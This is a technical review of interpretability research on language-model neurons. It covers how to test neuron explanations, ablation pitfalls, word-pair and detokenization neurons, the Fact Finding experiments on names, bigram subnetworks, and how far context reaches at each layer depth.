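Several explanations may fit the same texts, so showing that the neuron fires on many word problems is not enough to confirm one of them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of pets. Out of six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat.

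All three pictures that activate the neuron show animals, so "animal" fits as well as "pet" if researchers look only at those pictures. If they look only at pictures that match a proposed label, "dog" fits as well as "pet", since the neuron fires on both dogs. A measure that combines the two checks divides the number of pictures that both match the label and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one. It gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

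For the neuron in the example, "arithmetic word problem" might be too narrow a label. To test it, the researchers need texts that contain "how many" but no arithmetic, such as a survey about how many people vote. They also need word problems that ask "What is the total?" and lists of apples and coins with no question. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing an explanation on data that wasn't used to produce it, because the original examples are almost certain to fit.

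### Why a test can give the wrong answer

Input tests can mislead when the edited text is unnatural. "Mia has 12 opinions and some moods in two eras" changes the nouns, but a neuron might stop activating because the sentence is odd. Shuffling words makes the text even stranger, and deleting words changes the position of every later word. Replacing words with others of the same grammatical type and token count reduces these problems. Running several replacements that are strange in different ways also helps.

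Output tests can give the model activations that don't occur in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for studying models that score answers, treats zero ablation as unnatural by design and recommends it only when no suitable second prompt exists. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that its selected sub-network had to be larger to keep performing well when all the parts outside it were set to zero instead of to their means. Some parts that seem necessary under zero ablation may therefore be needed only to offset the disturbance it causes.

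A model can also compensate for the loss of a component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads, which contribute little until researchers disable the heads that normally perform the task. In one earlier study, later components restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a neuron that raises the right answer's logit by 1 would lower the logit by only 0.3, and the test would understate the neuron's contribution.

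Redundant neurons cause a similar error even when the rest of the model doesn't change. If ten neurons detect "how many", removing one may leave the answer unchanged, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the word pair. Removing all ten would show that it does. An input test avoids this problem because it measures each neuron's activation separately.

The eight-task experiment showed why random control neurons should come from the same layers as the neurons under test. The controls should also be about as active as the tested neurons, and the interventions should be equally strong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjusted how far they raised each neuron so that the model's next-token probabilities changed by a similar amount overall. Otherwise the judge might have picked the target neuron's texts because they were more distorted. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same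 choice between one target and two random neurons.

Input tests need controls as well. If inserting "how many" into the weather report makes the neuron fire, the researchers should also insert "how long", "so many" and "many how". If the neuron fires on all of them, it is probably responding to single words or to something general about questions and quantities.

### A task signal that is present but not in use

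A signal can be enough to identify the task throughout a prompt but have little effect on the answer at most tokens. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found this in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. Each prompt contained solved examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, followed by a new question. They trained simple classifiers to identify the task from the residual stream at the tokens shared by every prompt (the letters "Q" and "A", the colons after them and the line breaks).

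Once the prompt contained a complete example, the classifiers distinguished 14 tasks almost perfectly at all of these tokens. Vocabulary explains part of this, since translation prompts contain French and prompts about capitals contain place names. But accuracy stayed high on nine tasks with a shared vocabulary, such as picking the first or the last word of a list.

The researchers then copied the vector from one token into a prompt with a question but no examples. The vector from the colon just before the answer got the model to perform most of the tasks. Vectors from the other shared tokens, each copied to the matching place in the new prompt, produced almost no correct answers on most tasks.

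Li and colleagues restored some of the performance by copying the vector from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, so the boundary is not absolute. In prompts that combine several tasks, such as giving an opposite and then naming a company, the information for a later task appeared at the comma before its answer. Copying vectors between matching commas produced the right next answer 20% to 46% of the time, depending on the model, while copying vectors from the colon did so less than 1% of the time.

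This means that steady activity through the prompt is weak evidence that the model is using a neuron like the one in Mia's problem. An output test at a single token can also miss the neuron's effect. In the two of the 14 tasks that involved counting the fruits or colours in a short list, the copied vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the full set of examples gave. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks may depend on information spread over several tokens or layers, which copying one vector at one layer would not transfer. They worked with whole residual-stream vectors, mostly from middle layers, so the experiment does not identify what triggers any early neuron.

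### Signals that are easy to read but may not add up

Output tests usually change one component at a time and treat the effect as that component's contribution to the output, which assumes that effects add. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) argue that effects do not add for instructions. They gave OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters an instruction, such as to state the antonym of an adjective, followed by a query. They then copied the residual-stream vector at the instruction's last token into a prompt containing only a filler token and the query.

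The vectors for different instructions are linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries can divide them by task. A simple linear classifier identified the task with more than 98% accuracy even when the instructions were reworded. The effects of the vectors on the answer were less simple. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that copying them at two layers together often did more than the sum of the two separate effects:

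effect(i and j) ≥ effect(i) + effect(j)

The measure of the effect was the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if it is the model's top choice, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. In a 1B model trained to follow instructions, copying the vectors at layers 3 and 7 together raised this score by 0.05 on a task about whether an animal can fly. Copying them at only one of these layers was not among the ten best settings, the weakest of which raised the score by 0.02.

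Other results in the same model do not show an interaction. On the antonym task, patching layer 3 alone raised the score by 0.14, and patching layers 3 and 14 together also raised it by 0.14. Simple addition would give this result if layer 14 had no effect of its own. The result still satisfies the inequality, which allows the two sides to be equal. The significance tests do not resolve whether the layers interact, because they give p-values near zero even for entries where only one layer was patched and there was no combination to test. An interaction is therefore plausible for some tasks, but the evidence is too weak to support the claim that it holds across models and tasks.

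If such interactions are common, removing neurons one at a time will underestimate the importance of those that work only in combination, so it would be worth ablating a suspected word-problem neuron both alone and with other candidates. If a classifier can read the task from a vector, that does not show that doubling a neuron's activation doubles its effect.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced which attention heads in the 1B model lie on the most influential paths from the instruction to the answer. For three of four tasks, the pattern of heads was nearly the same in layers 0 to 3 and differed only in later layers. This suggests that the early layers handle different instructions similarly. But the tracing followed only the token each head attended to most, so it would largely miss a neuron that sums small contributions from many words.

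## Adjacent word pairs as the trigger

A neuron that detects a word pair receives the earlier word through an attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one token, so a tracing method that follows only the most-attended token is well suited to it. Early layers contain neurons that respond to particular word pairs, but there is much less evidence that task-specific neurons are among them.

### How a neuron can detect a pair

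In the phrase "social security", the residual stream at the token "security" starts as that word's embedding and contains nothing about the word before it. A previous-token head, which attends mostly to the token just before the current one, then adds a vector computed from "social". The neuron now receives both signals. If its weights match both and its bias is negative enough, it fires only when both are present.

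Gurnee and colleagues write this as an AND gate:

a = ReLU(x + y − 1)

Here x is the signal from the previous word and y is the signal from the current word. ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the invented example below, y is 1 when the current token is "security". The head gives 90% of its weight to the previous token, so x is 0.9 when that token is "social". Other words add nothing to x or y.

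| Text | x | y | x + y − 1 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| national security | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| social media | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| national media | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Neither word alone is enough to activate the neuron. Order matters too, because a word that arrives through the head passes through different weights than the current word does. In "security social", both words are present but each passes through the wrong weights, so the neuron stays inactive. In "social and security", the head attends mostly to "and", and the neuron hardly responds.

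A team at Google DeepMind used a measure called the non-linear excess to distinguish such a gate from a plain sum:

excess = a(both words) − a(first only) − a(second only) + a(neither)

The activations in the last column have an excess of 0.9 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.9. The values before ReLU are only sums, so their excess is 0.9 + 0.1 − 0 − 1 = 0. A neuron that either word alone can fully activate has a negative excess.

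A positive excess shows that the combination matters, but the other signal may not come from the adjacent word. Gurnee and colleagues discuss neurons that distinguish the English word "die" from the same letters in German or Dutch. Such a neuron could have a positive excess because it combines the current token with a general signal that the text is in Dutch. Changing only the adjacent word would distinguish this case from a neuron that responds to the word pair.

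*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports a similar two-step process in twelve language models, using English words that the tokenizer splits into two to six pieces. A few attention heads carry a weak signal from the preceding piece to the last one, where the MLP block in layer 1 combines it with the last piece's embedding. The process occurs mainly in the first 6–30% of the layers, and its depth depends on how the model encodes token positions. The paper describes the combination as a continuous transformation, so the sharp threshold in the table is a simplification.

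Researchers call this process detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives an example from earlier work, in which neurons respond to "Libertarian", a word the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". The same mechanism can combine the parts of split words and two-word phrases, since the model receives both as adjacent tokens.

Some neurons respond to familiar word pairs in general. *Localising recognition* used only ten pairs to find such a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Five were familiar, such as "hot dog" and "real estate", and five were odd, such as "Shark car" and "Bottle Loop". The post then used the model's weights to predict which other pairs should activate the neuron. These included "stock market" and "steering wheel", but also "facial clock" and "electrical flowers". The post gives no error rate for these predictions.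 Familiar pairs occur in almost any text, so this neuron is a poor candidate for a task-specific one.

### Detectors in the OPT models

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) searched for detectors in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT neurons use ReLU, so each one is either exactly zero or active. The researchers recorded when neurons were active on more than 5 million tokens of text from Wikipedia, Reddit, code and other sources. They then counted how many different tokens it took to account for at least 95% of each neuron's activations.

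In the largest models, a substantial share of the active neurons in the first half of the network responded to only one to five tokens. To count as a token detector, a neuron also had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors. Most detect variants of one word, such as its capitalized and lowercase forms.

The evidence for pairs is weaker. Voita and colleagues counted how many different bigrams accounted for each neuron's activations and again found fewer in larger models. They applied the stricter rule to trigrams (runs of three tokens), allowing up to 50 per neuron, and the number of trigrams with a detector rose sharply in the 30-billion-parameter model. They do not report a matching count of bigram detectors.

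The trigram rule can also accept neurons that detect a single word. Suppose a neuron fires on a rare token regardless of what comes before it, and that token occurs in only 30 different trigrams in the data. The neuron passes because it fires on those 30 trigrams and nothing else. To show that a neuron depends on the earlier words, the researchers would have to find or write texts in which the same last token follows different words and the neuron stays inactive.

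Voita and colleagues measured activity and output weights but did not remove the token detectors to see what changed. More than 80% of the detectors have output weights that lower the score of the token that triggers them, and many also raise the scores of likely next tokens. This suggests that the detectors help turn a representation of the current word into a prediction of the next one, which is useful for every task.

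Their data also show how a neuron can look more specialized than it is. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired in a sample of over 20 million tokens. Those neurons may be permanently inactive, or their triggers may be too rare to appear in the sample. Task comparisons usually use far less text, so a neuron with several rare triggers might fire on only one of them and seem to serve a single task.

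The results don't hold for every design. The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no such inactive neurons and no comparable concentration of detectors. Unlike the others, it applies normalization after each block instead of before it. Voita and colleagues report that later work found neurons that suppress particular tokens in other model families, but those findings do not confirm the counts of n-gram detectors.

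### Compound words across several neurons

Gurnee and colleagues tested pairs more directly, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 two-word expressions whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "prime factors", "living room" and "social security". For each one they collected 24-token passages from ordinary text:

- 2,000 that end with the pair, such as "social security"
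- 4,000 that end with the first word and a different second word, such as "social media"
- 4,000 that end with a different first word and the same second word, such as "national security"

They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognize the pair from the activations of one or a few neurons at the last token. For every expression, they found many single neurons that separated the pair almost perfectly from the near misses. A neuron that detects only "social" or only "security" could not do this. In Pythia, these neurons must be in the second layer or later because the first MLP block has no access to earlier tokens. The published examples come from layers 1 to 3 of the 16-layer, 1-billion-parameter model.

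On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated word combinations. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and to "International Coven". When the researchers searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those examples would not guess that the neuron also responds to "prime factors".

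A model can still identify a pair by combining several such neurons. Suppose "social security" activates three neurons at 2 each, for a total of 6. Another pair might activate one of them at 4 and leave the others at zero. Each neuron alone is ambiguous, but only "social security" takes the total above 5. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activation separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

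The weights fit this account. If many pairs share neurons, each neuron should have large input weights and a strongly negative bias, so that it activates only when both words of a pair are present. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. This evidence is indirect, because other functions could also require large weights and negative biases.

The probing result also has an alternative explanation, because the passages are real text and differ in more than their last two words. A passage that ends with "social security" may already have mentioned pensions or taxes, while one that ends with "social media" may have mentioned phones. A neuron that combined "security" with weak evidence about the topic might also separate them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that such contextual clues probably exist. Replacing "social" with "national" in the same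 passage would remove the other differences.

### How early layers combine the parts of a name

Names offer a clearer test, because you often can't infer much about a person from a first name or surname alone. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but a model should not conclude that anyone named Michael Duncan does. In the post series *Fact Finding*, the Google DeepMind team studied how Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

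Their experiments suggest three stages:

1. In layers 0 and 1, attention heads bring information about the first name to the last token of the surname.
2. In layers 2 to 6, the MLP blocks turn the combined name into a representation of the athlete that includes the sport.
3. Later attention heads, especially one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

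The researchers tested the second stage by giving the model only the athlete's name and replacing the output of every attention head from layer 2 onwards with its average. They could still read the correct sport from the vector after layer 6 for 85% of athletes, and for up to 94% when they included more layers. So the surname token had received most of the information needed from the first name by layer 2.

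The MLP block in layer 1 had little effect on this task, although *Inside the LLM Word Factory* reports that an MLP block it also numbers 1 combines word pieces. Looking up a fact about a person may require more steps than joining the parts of a word.

The team then asked whether single neurons do the combining. Under the simplest hypothesis, which they called single-step detokenization, each relevant neuron in layers 2 to 6 acts as an AND gate on the two names and directly adds what the model has learned about the person. This hypothesis makes three predictions, and all of them failed:

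- The MLP blocks should work independently of one another. But when the researchers replaced the signal from one MLP block to another with its average, performance fell, especially when the signal came from layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The researchers removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
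- The neurons that directly affect the answer should combine the names themselves. For the median neuron, its own activation function produced only about 23% of the non-linear excess, so most of the combining had already happened in earlier MLP blocks.

These tests have weaknesses. Replacing a signal with its average can do harm even if later blocks rely only on a fixed effect of the earlier one. The team also made many subjective choices when calculating the excess, though they say the result was robust to those choices. Together, the tests still make a single layer of independent AND gates unlikely for this task.

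Under the second hypothesis, hash and lookup, early MLP blocks give each full name its own scrambled representation, so that "Michael Jordan" no longer resembles "Michael Smith" because of the shared first name. Later blocks then use this representation to look up the sport. In the strong form of the hypothesis, the scrambling treats real and made-up names alike, and the scrambled representation contains no readable information about the sport.

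The strong form of the hypothesis also failed. The accuracy of classifiers reading the sport rose gradually from layer to layer, whereas the hypothesis predicted chance accuracy followed by a sudden jump. The MLP outputs were also larger for known names than for unknown combinations.

One prediction partly held. If an MLP block only added separate contributions from the two names, its outputs f would satisfy

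f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

because both sides contain the same four names. Most blocks departed from this equality by 60–70% of the amount expected if no additive structure remained. This supports a weaker version, in which the early blocks both scramble the names and add some information about the sport. The team consider that version plausible but very hard to disprove.

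These early layers also contain a neuron that looks specific to a topic. When one baseball player and one athlete from another sport are picked at random, neuron 6045 in layer 5 activates more strongly on the baseball player's name about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the neuron affects the answer.

This neuron responds to many names, not just one pair. Part of its input is baseball information already in the residual stream, and its activation seems to strengthen that signal. Outside the athlete prompts, it fires in news text about baseball, but also on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". An early neuron can therefore look like a baseball neuron on one set of prompts but respond to other things elsewhere. Replacing half of a name would often lower this neuron's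 activation, but that would only show that the activation depends on the name, not that the neuron itself combines the name's parts.

### Bigram prediction is a different operation

Bigram prediction, such as guessing "powder" after "baking", uses only the current token, so the first MLP block in Pythia can help with it even though it cannot detect a pair of adjacent words.

Chang and Bergen looked for the smallest part of a model that can make these predictions. They studied Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about 1 billion parameters and froze each model's weights. They then trained a mask that assigns every weight outside the embeddings and normalization a value between 0 and 1. Over the course of training, the values move towards 0 (remove the weight) or 1 (keep it). The mask minimizes

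loss = cross-entropy(bigram probabilities, masked model's predictions) + λ × average mask value

The first term is small when the masked model's predictions match how often each token follows the current one in ordinary text. The second penalizes keeping weights, so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork.

Chang and Bergen measured how closely subnetworks match bigram predictions by comparing surprisals, where a token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to it. In every model, they found a subnetwork whose surprisals correlated with true bigram surprisals at r > 0.95. The correlation stopped improving once the subnetwork had about 10 million weights, regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with only 0.17% of the eligible weights reached r = 0.959. The full model correlates much less with bigram predictions (r = 0.632) because it also uses earlier context.

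The first MLP block contains more of the subnetwork's weights than any other block. In Pythia 1B, 82.1% of the subnetwork's weights are in MLP blocks and 17.9% are in attention blocks. Removing the subnetwork made the model produce incoherent text that repeated a single common token, while removing a random set of weights with the same size and distribution across blocks had almost no effect. In Pythia 1B, the subnetwork also overlapped with the weights most useful for preserving the full model's predictions 15.3 times as much as expected by chance.

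The search is weaker evidence than the removal test. Chang and Bergen randomized all the weights in Pythia 1B except the input and output embeddings (the weights that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into scores for the next token), and still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986. Keeping only the trained embeddings and normalization gave a correlation of 0.628. Because a flexible search can assemble a bigram predictor from random weights, finding one in a trained model is weak evidence that the model uses it. The concentration in the first MLP block also appeared in an untrained model, so it may partly reflect the architecture and the search method.

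The removal test shows that these weights matter, but they may also do other work. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction in its early layers and then refines it. (The early learning of bigram statistics during training is a separate matter.)

A subnetwork is also a set of individual weights, not neurons. A neuron with some weights in the subnetwork may respond to one current word and raise the odds of several likely next words. If such a neuron were active mainly on recipes because it detects "baking", it would be a single-word detector. The importance of bigram subnetworks is therefore not evidence that task-specific neurons detect word pairs.

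### From pair detectors to task-specific neurons

A neuron that detects a word pair counts as task-specific only if the pair is common in prompts for one task and rare in prompts for the others. Standard wording can easily create this difference, as "how many" might in arithmetic problems. If the model also uses the pair to choose its answer, removing the neuron may lower accuracy on arithmetic more than on other tasks.

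A neuron that responds to many word pairs can look task-specific for a similar reason. The neuron that responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven" would be active only on mathematics if none of the other tasks contained any of its other triggers. It would no longer look specialized if it were tested on more varied text.

Standard wording is less likely to explain the neurons that Han and colleagues found, because the prompts they paired share nearly all their words. A neuron that detects two adjacent words could still score highly if one of those words was the one changed between prompts. This is more plausible for the language tasks, the only task family with substantial numbers of early neurons.

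Many grammatical choices depend on neighbouring words. When Han and colleagues removed language neurons, the models made errors in sentence structure and word forms. A neuron that detects "noticed those" could help the model choose a plural noun next, but so could one that detects "those" after any word, or one that recognizes plural phrases in general. Removing any of these neurons could cause the same error.

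A neuron's position in an early layer also doesn't show that it detects adjacent word pairs. Gibson identified hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to broader properties of the surrounding text, and a task-specific neuron in that layer could be one of them.

No published experiment appears to have tested task-specific neurons by splitting or inserting word pairs. Gurnee and colleagues compared complete pairs with near misses, but in neurons chosen because they responded to compound words. The Google DeepMind team split names, but measured neurons involved in recalling a sport. *Localising recognition* started from a handful of familiar and unfamiliar pairs and made no claim about tasks. The idea that task-specific neurons detect word pairs, as some other early neurons do, therefore remains untested, although it is plausible for neurons that respond to standard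 phrases.

The missing experiment would start with neurons selected by their effect on a task, with controls for prompt wording. For each neuron, researchers would find the adjacent word pair on which it fires most often, then replace the first word alone, the second word alone, and both together, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on "how many", 0.2 on "so many", 0.1 on "how long" and 0 on "so long". The non-linear excess is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7, so most of the activation depends on having both words.

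Inserting "how many" into unrelated text would then show whether the pair is enough to trigger the neuron. If the neuron is in the second layer or later, an earlier neuron may have detected the pair. Holding the outputs of the earlier MLP blocks fixed while changing the words would show how much of the excess comes from the neuron itself.

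## Layer depth and how much context a neuron can use

A word-pair detector needs information from only one neighbouring token. According to the layer-depth explanation, early neurons in general respond to short stretches of text because their layer gives them access to little else, so a neuron that responds to a whole instruction or topic must be in a later layer. The idea comes from image networks, whose design limits early neurons to small regions of the image.

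### Receptive fields in image networks

In a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, each unit computes its value from a small patch of the layer below. If the patches are 3 × 3, a first-layer unit depends on 3 × 3 pixels, a second-layer unit on 5 × 5 and a third-layer unit on 7 × 7. The area of the image that a unit depends on is its receptive field. A first-layer unit can detect an edge but not a face, because most of the face lies outside its receptive field.

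Even here, the full field overstates how much context a unit uses. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found that the influence of pixels follows a bell curve and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the full one. Central pixels have more influence because more paths connect them to the unit. Along one dimension, 27 paths lead from the pixels to a third-layer unit, including seven from the central pixel and only one from each of the two outermost pixels.

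### Reach in a transformer

Most language models have no such limit. With full attention, a head in any layer can attend to every earlier token, so even a first-layer neuron can receive information from the start of a long text. Pythia's first-layer neurons are an exception. The Google DeepMind team points out that GPT-2 Small has a first-layer head that finds earlier copies of the current token, and Gibson found neurons in the same layer that respond to the wider text.

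Depth sets a hard limit only when designers restrict attention. In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the last w tokens, including itself. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LT2*, prove how far information can travel when a model applies such a block repeatedly, and the same argument covers a stack of L separate layers:

reach = L(w − 1) + 1

The oldest token in the window is w − 1 tokens back. In the layer below, that token could itself draw on tokens up to w − 1 further back, so each layer adds w − 1 tokens. With a window of five:

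| Layers (L) | Calculation | Tokens within reach | Oldest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 4 + 1 | 5 | 4 back |
| 2 | 2 × 4 + 1 | 9 | 8 back |
| 3 | 3 × 4 + 1 | 13 | 12 back |

*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) gives the simpler formula Lw, which would be 15 for three layers. This is slightly too high because it double-counts the token where two windows meet.

The formula gives the reach of a neuron in layer L when attention runs before the MLP block, as in GPT-2. When the two run in parallel, as in Pythia, the neuron has only the reach that the formula gives for layer L − 1.

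Deng and colleagues distinguish the tokens that can influence a vector from those whose influence is large enough to matter. The effective reach is the distance back to the oldest token that matters. It can be much shorter than the maximum given by the formula, because averaging over a window dilutes each token's contribution and the residual stream passes a token's own vector straight on to the next layer.

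The effect can be strong. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of a token's vector at each layer comes from the same token in the layer below, and 10% comes from an equal average over that token and the four before it. After three layers, ignoring the MLP blocks, the token accounts for 78% of its own vector, the token four back for 5.4%, and the token twelve back for 0.0008%.

MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* concludes that effective reach stays close to the size of one window, however many layers a model has. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) makes the weaker claim that reach grows with depth, but more slowly than the formula suggests. Both claims are about typical influence, and training can produce exceptions because a head that puts nearly all its weight on one old token dilutes that token's influence much less.

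### Two versions that could hold under full attention

Without an attention window, the layer-depth explanation needs another reason for early neurons to depend on short stretches of text. One possibility is learned locality, where early heads can attend to any token but, after training, attend mainly to nearby ones.

The other is limited combination, meaning that an early layer may have access to the whole text but only in simple pieces. First-layer attention works with vectors for single tokens, so it can bring over "hot" and "dog" from 200 tokens back, but no vector for "hot dog" exists yet. Averaging the token vectors from a text about a dog on a hot day would give nearly the same result. Once a first-layer neuron has detected the pair and added its output at "dog", a second-layer head can carry that output to later tokens. A second-layer neuron can then respond to the phrase anywhere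 in the preceding text.

Pythia takes four layers to detect the phrase "hot dog" and use the result at a later token. Attention in the first layer brings information about "hot" to "dog", and a neuron in the second layer detects the pair. Attention in the third layer moves the result to the later token, where a neuron in the fourth layer can use it.

If learned locality is correct, replacing a word 100 tokens back should barely affect an early neuron. If limited combination is correct, the same replacement may have a clear effect, but regrouping the same distant words into different phrases should have little effect on a first-layer neuron.

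### Removing the earlier text

The Google DeepMind team tested learned locality in the fifth post of *Fact Finding*. They suspected that roughly the first 10–20% of layers process nearby tokens and that text more than ten tokens back comes in later. They took arbitrary passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and ran the model on each passage twice: once in full and once cut to the last few tokens. At each layer they compared the two residual-stream vectors at the final token:

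similarity = cos(r_full − μ, r_cut − μ)

Here μ is the average vector over all tokens. The team subtracted it because residual-stream vectors share a large component, which would make any two of them look alike. A similarity of 1 means the two centred vectors point in the same direction, so the missing text did not change the vector's direction.

When five tokens were kept, similarity was much higher in the early layers than in later ones. It fell gradually between layers 0 and 10, roughly levelled off, and rose in the last layer. But it was below 1 even in the early layers, and keeping ten tokens usually did not bring it close to 1. The team therefore describe the specialization as soft. They suggest squaring the similarity as a rough guide to how much information the two vectors share, so 0.9 means about 81%.

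Nearby words affect the vector from the start. When the team kept only the current token and a marker for the start of the text, similarity was much lower than with five tokens, even after layer 0. If early vectors consisted mostly of the current token, this cut would hardly have changed them.

Similarity also varied by type of token. After layer 0, with ten tokens kept, it was extremely high for word fragments and less common words, notably lower for common words such as "the", and substantially lower for punctuation. The team guesses that a model has to join the fragments of a word before it can do much else with them, but can start using distant text at a comma straight away. Cutting the text may also cause some of the difference, because models sometimes treat a full stop or line break near the start of a text specially.

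An average over ordinary text may understate how much distant context reaches early neurons at punctuation tokens. This matters for task-specific neurons because prompts often end in punctuation, such as "?", ":" or "=", and Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token.

A reader disputed the team's interpretation in the comments. The curves for five and ten tokens fall almost in parallel, and both start falling at once, so the reader argued that the model takes in near and distant text in the same layers and that near text simply matters more. A team member replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances, usually within one sentence, and that the claim was about text about 100 tokens back. The reader then asked why the team had not shown longer cuts.

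The reader's objection is strong. Differences carry over from one layer to the next, so similarity would start high and fall even if every layer used distant text equally. The layers where similarity falls fastest are better evidence of where the missing text enters, and for text more than ten tokens back, those are the early layers. If the model was Pythia 2.8B, which the team used elsewhere in the series, layers 0 to 10 are the first third of the network. Cutting the context to 50 and 100 tokens would show whether those layers use the rest of the sentence or the rest of the passage.

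Comparing whole vectors also reveals little about any one neuron. At a similarity of 0.9, about 19% of the centred vector's squared length is not shared with the other vector. A neuron whose input weights point in the direction of this unshared part could depend entirely on distant text.

### How far attention extends at each depth

The reader in the comments also suggested measuring attention distances directly. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) did this for Pythia, GPT-2 and Phi models, using one million tokens from the Pile. In these models, early layers gave a larger share of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers did.

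"The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs: Stages of Inference?" proposes that a model works in four overlapping stages. The model first joins nearby tokens into words and names, then builds up more abstract properties of the text, turns these into predictions of the next token, and finally removes what no longer helps the prediction. The finding that early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens supports the idea that the model learns to use local context in the first stage, but only on average. One head with broad attention can supply a neuron with distant text even if every other head in its layer attends to nearby tokens.

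Lad and colleagues also deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones. Either change ruined the predictions when it involved the first layer but did little harm in the middle layers, where swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Swapping should have done serious damage if each layer depended on the finished output of the layer just below it. Any limit that depth places on what a middle layer can combine therefore probably operates over a range of layers.

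Attention weights are an imperfect measure of influence, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, had already shown. They proved that when a text has more tokens than a head's vectors have entries, infinitely many attention patterns produce exactly the same output. They therefore measured influence in a different way, in BERT, an older 12-layer model that uses the text on both sides of each token:

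c(i,j) = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i and eⱼ is the vector at token j in a chosen layer. The numerator measures how much a small change in xᵢ would alter eⱼ, and the denominator is the sum of that quantity over all tokens, so the ratio is token i's share of the total influence on eⱼ.

Across 408 short texts averaging 58 tokens, a token's own embedding accounted for a median of 30.6% of the influence on that token after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. So after a single layer, most of the influence on a typical token comes from other tokens. The closest neighbours contributed most in the first layers, and tokens more than ten positions away contributed most in the deeper ones. Even in the last layer, each close neighbour contributed more than each distant token.

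Nothing in BERT's design favours nearby tokens, so Brunner and colleagues conclude that the model learned to favour them. The vector BERT uses to classify a text is an exception. It sits at a marker added to the start of the input, but in these two-sentence texts it drew mainly on tokens around the boundary between the sentences, roughly 30 positions away. Training can therefore override the preference for nearby tokens where a task requires it. BERT is much smaller and older than the models in most recent experiments, and it is only loosely comparable to GPT-2 or Llama because its attention covers tokens on both sides.

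*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) extracts a next-token prediction from every layer and compares the surprisals with those of a bigram model and a full language model. Early layers' predictions show limited sensitivity to context, and later layers' show more. This is weaker evidence about what information early neurons receive, because a layer can contain information about distant text that does not yet affect the predicted next token.

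### How much each layer combines

To test limited combination, researchers need texts in which distance stays short while the complexity of the information varies. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, used such texts with Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model. At each layer, Bogdan trained classifiers to extract three kinds of information:

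- a property of one item, such as whether the object in "An apple" is edible
- a relation between two items, such as whether "church" and "organ" are related
- the validity of an analogy between four items, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken"

Accuracy was highest in layers 2–7 for single items, layers 8–12 for pairs and layers 10–15 for analogies. All the texts had about a dozen words or fewer, so the distance between words is unlikely to explain this order. The result fits the idea that depth limits how much a model can combine, although the gap between pairs and analogies is small.

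Recognizing a relation between two items, such as "church" and "organ", requires knowledge about both, whereas a neuron can detect an adjacent word pair such as "baking powder" from the two tokens alone. Pair detectors in the first few layers are therefore compatible with Bogdan's result.

When Bogdan added about 100 words of unrelated text after the items and took the vector at the last word of that text, the classifiers still did better than chance, but their best layers were deeper. Placing the same text before the items barely changed accuracy. The shift to deeper layers therefore seems to come from carrying the information across the added words rather than from the longer prompt alone.

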